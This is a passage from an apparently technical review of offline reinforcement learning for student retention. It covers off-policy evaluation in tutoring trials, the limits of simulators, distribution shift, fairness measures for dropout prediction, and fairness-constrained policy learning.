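The forecast for second attempts was good, as the live gain was 87% of the predicted gain. The live gain in completed sessions was five times the forecast, but the two figures measure different things. The offline figure is an average over single pieces of help, from logged sessions in which pupils got random help after their other mistakes. In the live test, the policy could choose the help after every mistake in a session, so small gains may have added up. A university could have the same problem if it estimated the effect of one advising decision and then let the policy make that decision every term.

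Across all six science courses, live gains ranged from 4 to 10 points on second attempts and from 1.1 to 4.3 points in completed sessions. The smallest gain in completed sessions, in physics, could easily be due to chance.

Conditions for an offline estimate were close to ideal. Random assignment removed confounding and meant the logging probabilities were known. The policy made a separate choice for each question, and every piece of help had at least 100 records. The live test came only three months after the biology records ended, on the same website with the same kind of pupils.

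The learned policy gave the same help to everyone who missed a given question. When the researchers looked for benefits from tailoring help to each pupil, they found significant ones for only four of about 7,500 pieces of help. The close match between offline estimates and live results is therefore weak evidence that offline methods can work out which person needs which help, as a retention policy must.

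The live test compared the policy only with random help. In the offline data, always showing the paragraph led to correct second attempts 61.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the learned policy on the same questions. That simple rule was not tested live, so nobody knows how much the learned policy improves on it in practice.

### Choosing among policies at North Carolina State

Picking the best of several policies is harder than predicting that one policy will beat random choice. Gao, Yang and Chi studied policy selection in *Get a Head Start*, using a probability tutor that undergraduates at North Carolina State University use. The tutor presents 12 problems and decides whether students solve each one themselves, study a worked solution or work through it with the tutor.

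The researchers had records of 1,148 students for whom the tutor had made this choice at random. They trained three reinforcement-learning policies on the records. In the next semester, 140 students completed the course of problems and exams under one of four randomly assigned policies, the three learned ones and the old random rule. The outcome was a normalised learning gain, shown here multiplied by 100:

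$$\text{gain} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\sqrt{1 - \text{score before}}}$$

A student who improves from 75% to 85% has a gain of 20.

Before the semester, the researchers applied six standard off-policy estimators. One gave all four policies the same value. Most of the others gave the highest value to a policy that did better than the old rule but was not the best available. The most accurate of these estimates was still 9 points off that policy's live result.

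Adding synthetic student records reduced the smallest error to 3 points, but most of the estimators still selected the same inferior policy. Even a fairly accurate estimator can select the worse policy when the two are close. If two policies would produce gains of 15 and 17 points, errors of 3 points can reverse their order.

The recorded choices were random, as at CK-12, but each student's result depended on 12 of them. If the three options were equally likely, a policy with one fixed choice for each problem would have a 1 in 3¹² (531,441) chance of matching a student's whole record, so it would almost certainly match none of the 1,148 students. Random assignment removes confounding, but it doesn't ensure that the data include the long sequences of decisions a policy would make.

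Gao and her co-authors also built their own selector, which sorts students into four groups by their first interactions with the tutor and picks a policy for each group. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that the selector improved learning gains by 208% over the old rule and by 136% over the best standard methods. These percentages are hard to interpret because the average gain in earlier semesters was only about 1 point on this scale.

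The researchers evaluated the selector on students who had, by chance, received the policy it would have chosen, without using it to assign any policies. This comparison is fair when assignment is random, but it leaves few students. The selector made the same choice as the best standard methods for the two larger groups, which contained 122 of the 140 students. Its advantage over those methods therefore comes from the two small groups, where 13 students received one of the policies in question.

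| Group | Average gain under the standard methods' choice | Average gain under the selector's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Students who rushed through problems | -12 (4 students) | 24 (4 students) |
| Students who overused hints | -20 (3 students) | 32 (2 students) |

Gao and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 53 for the two students in the last cell. With their reported standard deviation of 11, a conventional interval would extend about 99 points on either side of the mean. The difference among students who rushed looks too large to be chance, but it is based on eight students.

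### Smaller trials and earlier failures

A tutor that teaches children about volume provides a weaker test. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) first let a program learn while 269 children used it. The program chose whether to answer a child's message with a hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a simple acknowledgement. The researchers then used the records to train fixed policies with 108 combinations of settings, and picked one by weighted importance sampling. The chosen policy imitated the average behaviour of the original program. The paper gives no predicted test score to compare with the live result.

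The chosen policy was then tried on a new and more varied group of children. On an 8-point test, the 17 children who used the tutor improved by an average of 0.70 points, while the scores of the 18 in the control group fell by an average of 0.22. The difference of 0.92 points was not statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for it, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from -0.5 to 2.3 points.

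The benefit for lower performers named in the paper's title is based on children who scored 0 to 2 before the lesson. In the second trial, seven of these children had the tutor and five did not. Those with the tutor gained 2.3 points on average and did better than the others, but the difference was no longer significant after Ruan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The control group also had neither the story nor the chat guide, so even a clear difference would not have shown that the learned choice of replies caused it.

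*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* describes a classroom trial at North Carolina State with 104 students in three groups. In two groups, students chose how to work on each problem unless a learned policy overrode them. In the third, the tutor assigned how to work on each problem without adapting to the student. One policy learned to imitate student choices from a small set of past sessions. The other was trained with conservative Q-learning on a much larger set of records. After adjustment for earlier scores, students with the imitating policy did significantly better on the final test than those with the Q-learning policy, and the imitating policy overrode students less than half as often. The policies differed in several ways, so the trial can't show why one did better, but more records and an explicit reward did not produce the better policy.

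Gao and colleagues cite earlier studies, from 2014 and 2016, in which offline selection led to ineffective policies. Ruan and colleagues list five settings where reinforcement learning helped learners, from a fractions game to university physics, and cite two studies where it did little better than a reasonable alternative. The full record may be worse, since researchers are less likely to publish a policy that failed.

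Scarce data can explain some disappointing results. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* discusses a 2022 experiment by Prihar and colleagues in which a learning algorithm chose help for 2,923 questions. The algorithm had an average of only 6.5 records for each piece of help and did only slightly better than random choice.

### Why a simulator cannot validate a policy

Researchers who can't run a live trial often try a policy on simulated students. The Open University simulation by da Silva and colleagues, described earlier, shows what such a test measures. If $h_t$ is a student's probability of withdrawing in week $t$, the probability of still being enrolled after $T$ weeks is

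$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

When a student has not used the course website for a week, the simulation adds two weeks of support and lowers the student's weekly dropout risk, $h_t$, during them by a percentage the researchers choose. Lowering any $h_t$ must raise $S(T)$, the chance of staying enrolled. For example, a student with a 2% weekly risk has a 69.5% chance of staying enrolled for 18 weeks, and cutting that risk by a fifth for two weeks raises the chance to 70.1%. The simulation would show this gain even if the support did not help real students.

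| Assumed cut in weekly risk during support | Resulting rise in enrolment at week 18 |
|---|---|
| 8% | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 2.7 points |
| 60% | 8.7 points |

The right-hand column is roughly a fixed multiple of the left-hand one, and da Silva and colleagues call the positive result "definitional". The smallest cut corresponds to about 106 more of the 9,778 students in the test data staying enrolled. Its bootstrap interval is less than 0.03 points wide because resampling students does not test the assumption that support lowers risk by 8%.

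Another version changes the student's record instead of the risk. It assumes that a message brings an inactive student back to the website, and the model then recalculates the risk from the new activity. In this version, enrolment rises by 1.2 points. But students who log in unprompted may be more committed than those who log in because of a message, so the same activity may not indicate the same risk.

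Nguyen's simulated retention policy, in Talk by Students, relied on the same data. The data contain no record of help, so the effects of an automated message or a tutoring session could not have been estimated from them and had to be assumed. The reported rise in completion among vulnerable students was statistically significant, but running more episodes can make almost any simulated difference significant.

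A simulator built from records that do include help repeats any errors in those records. In the earlier coaching example, an unrecorded crisis made coaching look harmful, and the offline forecast was 77.3% retention if nobody was coached. A test on a million simulated students would also give 77.3%, although the true figure was 72%.

A policy trained in a simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly doubles a student's chance of staying after a third phone call, the policy will learn to make third calls. Girard and colleagues warn that policies optimised in simulation can overfit the student model and fail with real students.

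Simulators are still useful for finding programming errors and checking whether an algorithm can recover a known answer. Ruan and colleagues used one to choose the size of their neural network before any child used the tutor. A university could also simulate a policy under several different assumptions and drop it if it does badly under all of them.

### What changes when a policy goes live

An offline estimate that is accurate for past students can be wrong for future ones. This problem is called distribution shift, which occurs when the cases a policy is used on differ from those in the data it was built from.

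New students may differ from old ones. Suppose coaching raises retention by 10 points among students who commute and by 2 points among those who live on campus. If half the students in the records commuted, the average effect was 6 points. If only a fifth of next year's students commute, it will be 3.6. An analyst can correct for this by giving each past student the weight

$$\omega(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

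where $p(x)$ is the share of students with characteristics $x$. Commuters would get a weight of 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, and the others 1.6. Girard and colleagues use weights of this kind in their tutoring data. The correction works only if the relevant characteristic is in the records and the effect within each group stays the same.

The mix of students can change even during a study. Ruan and colleagues added new sources of recruits while their first program was learning, and the children's starting scores varied considerably over time. They think this variation is probably the main reason the program had not settled on a stable policy after 28 updates.

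A policy can also create situations that were rare or absent before. Girard and colleagues point out that later rounds of tutoring data include only students who kept going, who may be more motivated or more able. The same is true of university records. Suppose 600 of 1,000 students used to reach the third year, and 90% of those graduated. If a new policy gets 700 students to the third year, the old rate predicts 630 graduates. But if only half of the extra 100 students graduate, because the problems that nearly made them leave remain, the total will be 590.

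Staffing matters more in advising than in tutoring. A hint is the same however many pupils see it, but the value of a meeting depends on the advisor and the time available. Suppose advisors coached 250 students and raised their retention by 10 percentage points, keeping 25 more enrolled. A policy that recommends coaching for 500 students would appear to keep 50 more enrolled. If the same advisors have to halve each meeting's length, and the effect halves too, the policy will still keep only 25. The forecast would also be wrong if experienced advisors left before the launch.

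Students may respond differently to repeated reminders. Suppose past students got one reminder a term and 20% acted on it. A policy that sends six a term would get a response from 74% of students if each reminder worked as well as the first, but from only 35% if the response rate halved with each one. The university can't tell from its old records which would happen, because no student in them got more than one reminder a term.

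Something similar may have affected the classroom trial with overrides. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, training records for reinforcement learning commonly come from sessions in which the tutor made the decisions or chose at random. Such records can't show how students react when software rejects a choice they have just made.

### How far the tutoring results carry over to retention

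The CK-12 result gives a university some reason to trust an offline forecast about a single, randomised decision whose outcome is known quickly. For example, a university could randomly vary the wording of a financial aid reminder and measure how many students file on time. Deciding which students get grants and coaching over four years is a very different problem. The closest tutoring evidence for it is the North Carolina State experiment, in which most standard methods did not find the best policy.

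Delayed outcomes are harder to predict even within one practice session. In CK-12's biology course, the choice of help had a statistically significant effect on second attempts for 83% of questions, but on session completion for only 10%. The average gap between the best and worst help for a question was 23 percentage points for second attempts and about 4 for completion. The number of records needed to detect a gap is proportional to the outcome's variance divided by the square of the gap, so detecting the completion gap takes about 11 times as many records, even though completion comes only minutes later. Between an advising call and graduation, a student may take dozens of courses and change jobs or housing, so the call's effect will usually be even harder to detect.

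Universities also have far fewer students to learn from. The biology test compared about 62,000 sessions in nine days, while the Espírito Santo records cover 1,342 students over ten years. If a university randomly assigned 1,342 students to the learned policy or current practice, and about half graduated, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 5 percentage points. Even if a forecast gain of 5 points were exactly right, the trial might fail to distinguish it from no effect.

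Tutoring researchers can leave out people who stop early. The offline analysis at CK-12 excluded sessions with fewer than five questions, and the North Carolina State results cover students who finished all the problems and exams. A retention study can't exclude people who stop early, because it has to measure who leaves.

Slow results also make it harder to learn from a wrong forecast. CK-12 can compare a forecast with live data, correct its method and try again within months. A university that waits five years for graduation figures may have different advisors, aid rules and students by then, so it may not be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong from the start or became wrong later.

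The tutoring studies also don't support a standard discount that a university could apply to offline estimates, such as expecting every live gain to be half the forecast. In the same CK-12 test, the live gain was 0.87 times the forecast for one outcome and about 5 times for another.

A university can start building its own evidence by recording a forecast before each live test, for the same students, outcome and period that the test will measure. If the forecast for next-term enrolment is a gain of 6 points and the trial finds a gain of 1, the university will know within months that its method needs work. If the forecast is accurate, the university can trust its next forecast of next-term enrolment more, but it will still have to wait to learn whether more students graduate.

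## Testing for unequal effects across student groups

An accurate forecast of a policy's average effect can hide harm to some students. For example, a hypothetical policy might raise retention by 4 percentage points for 9,000 students and lower it by 6 points for another 1,000. It would retain 360 more students in the larger group and 60 fewer in the smaller one. The net gain of 300 students out of 10,000 is an average increase of 3 points, which doesn't show the loss in the smaller group.

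Past records may not reveal the harm either. Suppose they give an effective sample size of 4,500 for the larger group but only 50 for the smaller one, because advisors treated those students very differently from the way the policy would. With retention near 75%, the 95% margin of error for the smaller group is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{50}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 points either way. Even if the estimate were exactly right, its interval would run from an 18-point loss to a 6-point gain, so it could not rule serious harm in or out. The overall gain would meanwhile look secure, with an interval from about 1.3 to 4.7 points. Cutting the smaller group's margin to 3 points would take an effective sample size of about 800.

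### Four things that can be unequal

Groups of students can differ in how accurately a system predicts their outcomes, how often they get help, how much they gain from it, and how many of them stay enrolled. Equalizing one of these can make another less equal.

A hypothetical university has two groups of 10,000 students and can coach 4,500 students in total. Without coaching, 80% of group A and 70% of group B would stay. Coaching raises retention by 8 percentage points in group A but only 4 in group B, perhaps because many students in group B work when advisors hold meetings. For simplicity, the example assumes the effect is the same for every student in a group. The first row of the table uses a risk list with equal error rates. In both groups, the list flags 60% of the students who would leave without coaching and 10% of those who would stay.

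| What the university aims for | Coached, A and B | Extra students kept, A and B | Final retention, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction error | 2,000 and 2,500 | 160 and 100 | 81.6% and 71.0% | 10.6 points |
| Equal access to coaching | 2,250 and 2,250 | 180 and 90 | 81.8% and 70.9% | 10.9 points |
| Equal total benefit | 1,500 and 3,000 | 120 and 120 | 81.2% and 71.2% | 10.0 points |
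| Smallest final gap | 0 and 4,500 | 0 and 180 | 80.0% and 71.8% | 8.2 points |
| Most students kept | 4,500 and 0 | 360 and 0 | 83.6% and 70.0% | 13.6 points |

Equal error rates and equal access both widen the gap, which was 10 points before any coaching. Giving every place to group B narrows it most but retains only half as many extra students as giving every place to group A. An algorithm rewarded only for total retention would choose the last row.

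The figures in the table also depend on the coaching staying the same. If evening meetings raised the effect in group B to 8 points, the university would keep 360 extra students however it divided the places, so it could narrow the gap without retaining fewer students overall. A difference in benefit is therefore a reason to look at how the help could be improved before debating who should get it.

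### Errors in predicting college success

Most research on fairness in retention concerns prediction error. Researchers use several fairness measures, which differ in what must be equal across groups.

| Measure | What must be the same in every group |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of students whom the model predicts will graduate |
| Equal opportunity | Among students who graduate, the share whom the model wrongly predicted would fail |
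| Predictive equality | Among students who do not graduate, the share whom the model wrongly predicted would succeed |
| Equalised odds | Both of those error rates |
| Calibration | Among students with the same score, the share who graduate |

These measures conflict when groups graduate or leave at different rates. If a share $p$ of a group would leave, and a list flags a share $t$ of those students and a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of flagged students who would leave is

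$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

With the example's equal error rates, this is 60% in group A and 72% in group B, so a flag means something different in each group. The two figures could match only if the list flagged nobody who would have stayed, or if its error rates differed between the groups. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no method can achieve calibration, equalised odds and statistical parity together when groups succeed at different rates.

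Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, measured the error rates of models that predict who will earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. They used data from a national survey of 15,244 Americans who had attended four-year colleges, with 27 common predictors such as school grades and family income. They trained each model on four-fifths of the students, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The models were right about 77% of the time. The table gives the errors of the random forest model.

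| Error | Asian | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | 6% | 12% | 21% | 19% |
| Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | 73% | 65% | 28% | 33% |

How these errors would affect students depends on how a college uses the predictions. The American Educational Research Association's summary of the study, *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, notes that they could lead a college to deny admission to Black and Hispanic applicants, but could also bring such students more support. If a college offered coaching to everyone predicted to fail, it would miss about two-thirds of the White students who needed it and about one-third of the Black students who did. It would also coach more Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated anyway, which takes up staff time and may lead capable students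 to think the college expects them to fail.

*Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2023), a study of Virginia's community colleges, shows that two measures of the same model can lead to opposite conclusions. The study used one model to predict whether a student would pass a course with at least a C, and another to predict whether a student would earn a credential within six years. The course model used more than five million course enrolments. Among students who did not pass, it correctly identified 52% of White students and about 60% of Black students, which suggests that Black students would get more of any help assigned using the model.

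But Black students did worse than White students with the same score. In the lowest 30% of scores, 53.8% of White students passed, compared with 47.2% of Black students. A college with limited places would therefore have given some places to White students who were at lower risk than Black students it left out. Bird and colleagues estimated how many by swapping students on and off the list until those selected from each group had the same pass rate. For a list of the lowest tenth of scores, this raised the share of Black students selected from 14.1% to 17.3%.

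A weakness of the swapping method is that average pass rates on a list can differ even if students just at the cut-off have equal risk, because one group may have more members far below it. The result is more convincing for the course model, where the gap appeared at nearly every score, than for the credential model, where the scores looked better calibrated in the lower half. The size of the bias also depended on the cut-off. The journal version, *Are algorithms biased in education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2025), reports that bias in the credential model was over five times higher for the lowest tenth of students than for the lowest half, while the course model showed the reverse. A university should therefore measure errors at the cut-off it will use.

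Correcting a model's predictions after it makes them has had mixed results. McConvey and colleagues tested six such corrections on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, under the restrictions a college faces when a vendor will not let it change the model. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two favoured already advantaged groups, because the code used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Gándara and colleagues instead tried four methods that adjust the data or the training. The best reduced the gaps for Black and Hispanic students on every measure, but none removed them.

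None of these studies measured whether the help benefited students. At the City University of New York, reminders worked least well for the students ranked first on a risk list. A list with equal error rates across student groups could also prioritize the students who benefit least.

### Whether to use race as an input

Some universities have tried to make risk scores fairer by removing race from the model. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) describes Navigate, advising software made by EAB. At the universities whose data the outlet obtained, Navigate rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of White students. Nearly all the universities the outlet examined used race as an input. The software also showed advisors how a student's risk would drop if the student changed majors. Experts told The Markup that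 this could push Black students out of science and engineering, so extra attention from an advisor did not necessarily help them. Texas A&M removed the scores from advisors' screens and asked EAB for models without race.

Removing race from a prediction model may change little, because other data, such as a student's postcode, high school and family income, can stand in for it. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested the effect of removing protected attributes in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* Protected attributes are traits, such as race and gender, on which the law forbids discrimination, but the researchers also counted financial need and being the first in a family to attend college. They trained models with and without these attributes on 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at one American university, holding back the 2018 intake for testing.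 For residential students, both versions were right 83.9% of the time. For online students, the models were right 75.8% of the time with the attributes and 75.6% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The attributes did move some students up or down the risk list. In a list of 14,275, residential students who were the first in their family to attend college fell by an average of 62 places, and other residential students rose by 27. Yu and colleagues count this as a small gain in fairness because it narrows the gap in predicted risk. However, if the university used the list to allocate coaching, first-generation students would get slightly less of it, even though they drop out more often.

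In Virginia, by contrast, adding race to the course model raised the predicted risk of Black students, which would have brought them more help and reduced the calibration gap. Adding race to the credential model slightly widened the gap, although the same researchers had built both models from the same colleges' records.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue for including race as a predictor. They say a preference for fairness should change how an organisation uses its predictions, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups, but not the predictions themselves. In their college admissions example, including race improved both equity and efficiency. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* concludes that, on balance, such data do more for fairness as a check on a model than as an input to it, partly because an advisor can't act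 on a student's race and the categories describe people poorly.

The two sides agree that a university needs demographic data. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, points out that discarding this data makes bias harder to detect. A university can keep the data for testing even if the policy never uses it.

For a policy, as opposed to a risk score, the argument depends on whether the effect of help differs between groups. The Espírito Santo policy used only academic features, so it would recommend the same help to two students with the same grades even if the help suited only one of them. Adding race could improve the choice if race helped predict who benefits. But in the coaching example, the obstacle was a job during office hours. If the university recorded students' working hours, it would identify the right students in both groups and also learn what to change.

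### How unequal records shape a policy

If a university rarely gave one group a certain kind of help, its records contain little evidence that the help works for that group. Conservative learning can then continue the pattern by avoiding that help for the group. In the invented table below, a grant works about equally well in two groups, but the university gave far fewer grants to group B. The lower bounds have 95% confidence.

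| Group and help | Students | Graduated | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no help | 800 | 60% | 57% |
| A, grant | 400 | 66% | 62% |
| B, no help | 200 | 60% | 54% |
| B, grant | 20 | 65% | 44% |

A conservative algorithm would offer the grant to group A and nothing to group B. Once it was in use, the university would collect more evidence about grants in group A and none about grants in group B, so retraining on the new records would not correct the mistake. The algorithm's caution protects students from untested help, but it most disadvantages the students the university neglected before.

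Records can also make good help look ineffective for one group because of how staff delivered it. If coaching took place only in office hours, an algorithm trained on those records would learn that coaching does little for students with jobs, and could not learn that evening coaching would have worked. Past advisors also did not necessarily favour one group consistently. Schechtman and colleagues cite research on hiring and other fields in which human discretion sometimes amplified bias and sometimes reduced it.

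Missing data add to the problem. In Virginia, the calibration gap was more than twice as large among first-term students, who had no college grades on record, as among returning students. Black students were also more likely to have only one term of records. Bird and colleagues filled the missing grades with zeros and added a marker showing which grades were missing. Without such a marker, a model could treat a new student the same as one who had failed every course.

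When Bird and colleagues reduced the rest of the training data until it was no larger than the Black group, the gap in the course model stayed about the same, so having too few Black students in the data was not the main cause. They conclude that the colleges' records are less informative about what makes Black students succeed, and suggest adding high school records or surveys of new students. The surveys would help only if students in every group answered them at similar rates.

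Leaving out students with incomplete records can remove much of a group from the analysis. A university that dropped everyone without an admissions test score might drop most of its older students, then apply the policy to them anyway. Gándara and colleagues left out students with incomplete records in their main results, but repeated the analysis with estimated values for the missing data. Outcomes can be missing too. If the records count transfers as dropouts, help will look less effective in any group whose members often transfer and graduate elsewhere.

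### Choosing groups and harm limits in advance

Before seeing any results, a university should name the student groups it will check. Otherwise it can overlook a group that was harmed, or check so many groups that one appears to benefit by chance. The tutor that Ruan and colleagues tested seemed to help the lowest scorers in both trials. But in the larger trial, where 41 low scorers used the tutor, the difference from the control group was not statistically significant.

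Broad groups are easier to measure but can hide differences. When Gándara and colleagues combined Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into one category, they could no longer see that the models were less fair to Black students than to Hispanic students. Narrow groups soon become too small to measure reliably. Five racial categories, two sexes, and yes-or-no entries for first-generation status and disability produce 40 combinations. The 1,342 students at Espírito Santo would average about 34 per combination, and any weighting would reduce the effective sample size further.

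Checking more groups also widens each group's confidence interval. If the university divides its 5% error rate among 20 groups, as it would among several policies, the margin of error for a group with an effective sample size of 50 grows from 12 percentage points to about 18. It is therefore better to test only a few groups, chosen because the university has reason to expect a different effect on them or has a special duty to protect them from harm.

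The university must also decide how much harm it would accept and who bears the burden of proof. One possible rule is that no group's retention may fall by more than 2 points. If the university requires evidence that each group is within that limit, the smaller group in the opening example would need an estimated gain of at least 10 points, because its margin of error is 12 points. The policy would almost certainly fail this test, and the 9,000 students who would benefit from it would miss out.

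If the university instead requires clear evidence of harm before rejecting a policy, the estimated loss for the smaller group would have to exceed 12 points. A policy that truly lowered that group's retention by 6 points would pass about five times in six. The choice between the two rules matters more than the exact limit, because the first rule protects small groups while the second protects the average.

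Each group also needs its own check on support. Suppose that for 5% of students, a policy recommends an action that few or no similar students received. Among 10,000 students that is 500 people, and if all of them belong to the group of 1,000, half of that group's recommendations have little or no evidence behind them. A university should therefore require reports on effective sample size and simple baselines for every group on its list, as well as for the whole student body.

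A simulation can't replace these checks. The simulation by da Silva and colleagues includes a monitor for gaps by gender and disability, and the simulated support changed those gaps by only about 0.05 percentage points. But the effect of support was an assumption, so the monitor would not show whether real support worked badly for disabled students.

### Borrowing evidence from other groups

Pooling can make an estimate for a small group more precise by combining it with the estimate for everyone. A common form is

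$$\hat\Delta_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\hat\Delta_{g} + (1-w)\,\hat\Delta_{\text{all}}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_g^2}$$

where $\hat\Delta_g$ is the estimated change in retention for the group, $\hat\Delta_{\text{all}}$ is the estimate for all students, $\text{SE}_g$ is the group's standard error, and $\tau$ is how much true effects typically vary between groups. The noisier the group's own estimate, the less weight it gets.

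In the opening example, the smaller group's estimate is -6 points with a standard error of 6.1, and the overall estimate is +3. If the analyst assumes that true effects typically differ by about 3 points, the group's own estimate gets a weight of 0.19. The pooled estimate is a gain of 1.3 points, with an interval from about -4 to +6.5. This interval is less than half as wide as the one from the group's data alone, but it excludes the true effect, a loss of 6 points.

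With an assumed variation of 10 points, the weight rises to 0.73 and the pooled estimate is a loss of 3.5 points. Data from only a few groups provide little evidence about which assumption is right. Pooling is reasonable if the university has good reason to expect similar effects, but it is least accurate for a group that responds unusually, which is the group it is most important for a fairness test to detect. The university should publish the unpooled estimate beside the pooled one.

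Using a separate model for each group is no safer. In Virginia, separate models for Black and White students reduced the calibration gap for courses but increased it for credentials at most cut-offs.

### Training a policy under a fairness limit

A university can also limit the difference in average reward between student groups while training the policy. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) does this with logged data, giving more weight to the rewards of the group doing worse and less to those of the group doing better. It uses doubly robust estimates to check whether the policy meets the limit. The method covers single decisions, so it would suit a one-off grant better than four years of advising.

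Limiting the gap has a drawback, since a policy can shrink it by making the better-off group do worse. If 80% of one group and 70% of another stay, cutting the first figure to 75% meets a 5-point limit without helping anyone. A limit on harm avoids this:

$$\text{maximise } V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_g(\pi) \ge -\delta \ \text{ for every group } g$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the average retention expected under policy $\pi$, $L_g(\pi)$ is a lower confidence bound on the change in group $g$'s retention compared with current practice, and $\delta$ is the largest loss the university would accept. If the bound is valid, a policy that lowers a group's retention by more than $\delta$ is unlikely to pass. This limit leaves fewer policies to choose from, and perhaps none if one group has little data. It also does not narrow existing gaps between groups, so a university that wants to narrow them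 must include that goal in the reward.

Methods with stronger guarantees need more than past records. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the gap within its limit with high probability throughout training by considering only policies whose largest plausible gap is within the limit. But it has to start from a policy that already meets the limit. If current practice leaves a 10-point gap and the limit is 5 points, the university has no known starting point. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) handles very many overlapping groups, but assumes the algorithm can try out policies and observe the results, which a university should not allow before it has evidence of safety.

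A fairness setting may also fail to work as intended. Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*, built a predictor of at-risk students with a setting meant to trade accuracy against equalised odds. Adjusting it changed little, which they attribute to problems in how the system learned from the two goals. Before relying on such a setting, a university should confirm that adjusting it changes the results for students.

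The most detailed example close to student support comes from health care. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a programme for patients on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. The researchers work for Waymark, the company that supplied the data. Each week, the programme's staff decide whom to contact and what to do, such as phone, visit or arrange social services. The researchers defined nine actions and a reward that was negative for adverse events, such as an acute medical event, and zero otherwise.

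Their method first predicts the risk of an adverse event from a patient's record. It then sets a risk threshold for each group and calls every record below it safe. Finally, it trains a policy on the actions that staff took in the safe records only. Basu and colleagues set the thresholds in two ways:

| Rule for the thresholds | Records called safe, by racial group | Adverse events among them |
|---|---|---|
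| Equal coverage: about the same share of each group counts as safe | 87.5% to 88.1% | 1.1% to 1.2% |
| Capped harm: as many records as possible, within a limit on adverse events | 99.6% to 99.7% | 1.6% to 1.8% |

The harm cap had very little effect because nearly all the records met it. A single threshold for everyone gave an adverse-event rate of roughly 1.1%, and the cap allowed 2 percentage points more, or about 3.1%. A limit that sounds strict can have no effect when the harm is rare, so a university should check how many recommendations its own limit would block.

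The method would also need changing before a university could use it. The risk score describes the patient's situation, not the action, so "safe" means the patient was unlikely to have an adverse event, not that a visit or call would do no harm. If a university treated dropping out as the adverse event, the equal-coverage rule would remove from training roughly the tenth of each group most likely to leave, and the policy would learn nothing about the students for whom advisors most need guidance.

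Basu and colleagues found no detectable difference in value between their policy and a simpler one that reweights groups. The doubly robust estimates were -0.157 and -0.158, with almost identical intervals. The researchers say that rare rewards, simple features and policies close to past practice would make any methods look alike, so the result does not show that fairness can be achieved without losing value. A neural-network comparison gave values from -4.3 to +4.2 in different runs, although no policy could score above zero.

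Small samples made some of the group estimates imprecise. The 95% interval for the policy's value ran from -0.151 to -0.107 for 713 White patients and from -0.224 to -0.103 for 99 Asian patients, which is nearly three times as wide. A difference in value that would be obvious among White patients could therefore go unnoticed among Asian patients.

### Keeping current practice where evidence is thin

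When a group has fewer than 200 records, Basu and colleagues use the threshold for all patients instead of a group-specific one, because estimates from so few records were unstable. But this means the groups with the least data get a threshold derived mostly from other patients.

The safer choice for a university is to leave such a group on current practice. If the policy in the opening example covered only the 9,000 students it helps, it would retain 360 more of them and harm nobody in the other group. The difference in retention between the two groups would grow by 4 percentage points, compared with 10 if the policy covered everyone. This protects the other group only if its students keep getting the help they get now. If advisors spend more time on the 9,000, the other students will get less help even though the policy doesn't apply to them.

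A policy that falls back to current practice when evidence is thin can also affect groups unequally, even if its rules don't mention them. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested software that predicts school pupils' answers and declines to predict when it is uncertain, which it did about 20% of the time. The rate was 19–22% for every gender category, but rose from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older pupils faced harder questions. A university should measure how often its policy falls back to current practice in each group.

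If the university falls back on current practice, students may miss help that would have worked, and any unfairness in that practice will continue. The university will also remain as uncertain as before. It could instead offer a well-understood form of help, such as extra tutoring, to randomly chosen members of the group. This would start to provide the missing evidence without first subjecting them to a policy learned mostly from other students.

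## What trials of data-driven advising have found

Researchers have also used random assignment to test advising systems that universities already run. In these trials, software predicted which students might leave or flagged a problem such as a missed deadline, and people decided how to respond. None of the systems was a reinforcement-learning policy, but the trials are still the closest evidence from real use, because a learned policy would have to work through the same advisors, messages and meetings.

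### Eleven universities and no average gain

The largest trial, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), began in autumn 2016 at 11 large public universities in the United States. It produced the Georgia State advising logs discussed earlier. The research organisation Ithaka S+R evaluated the trial and reported the final results in *MAAPS Advising Experiment*.

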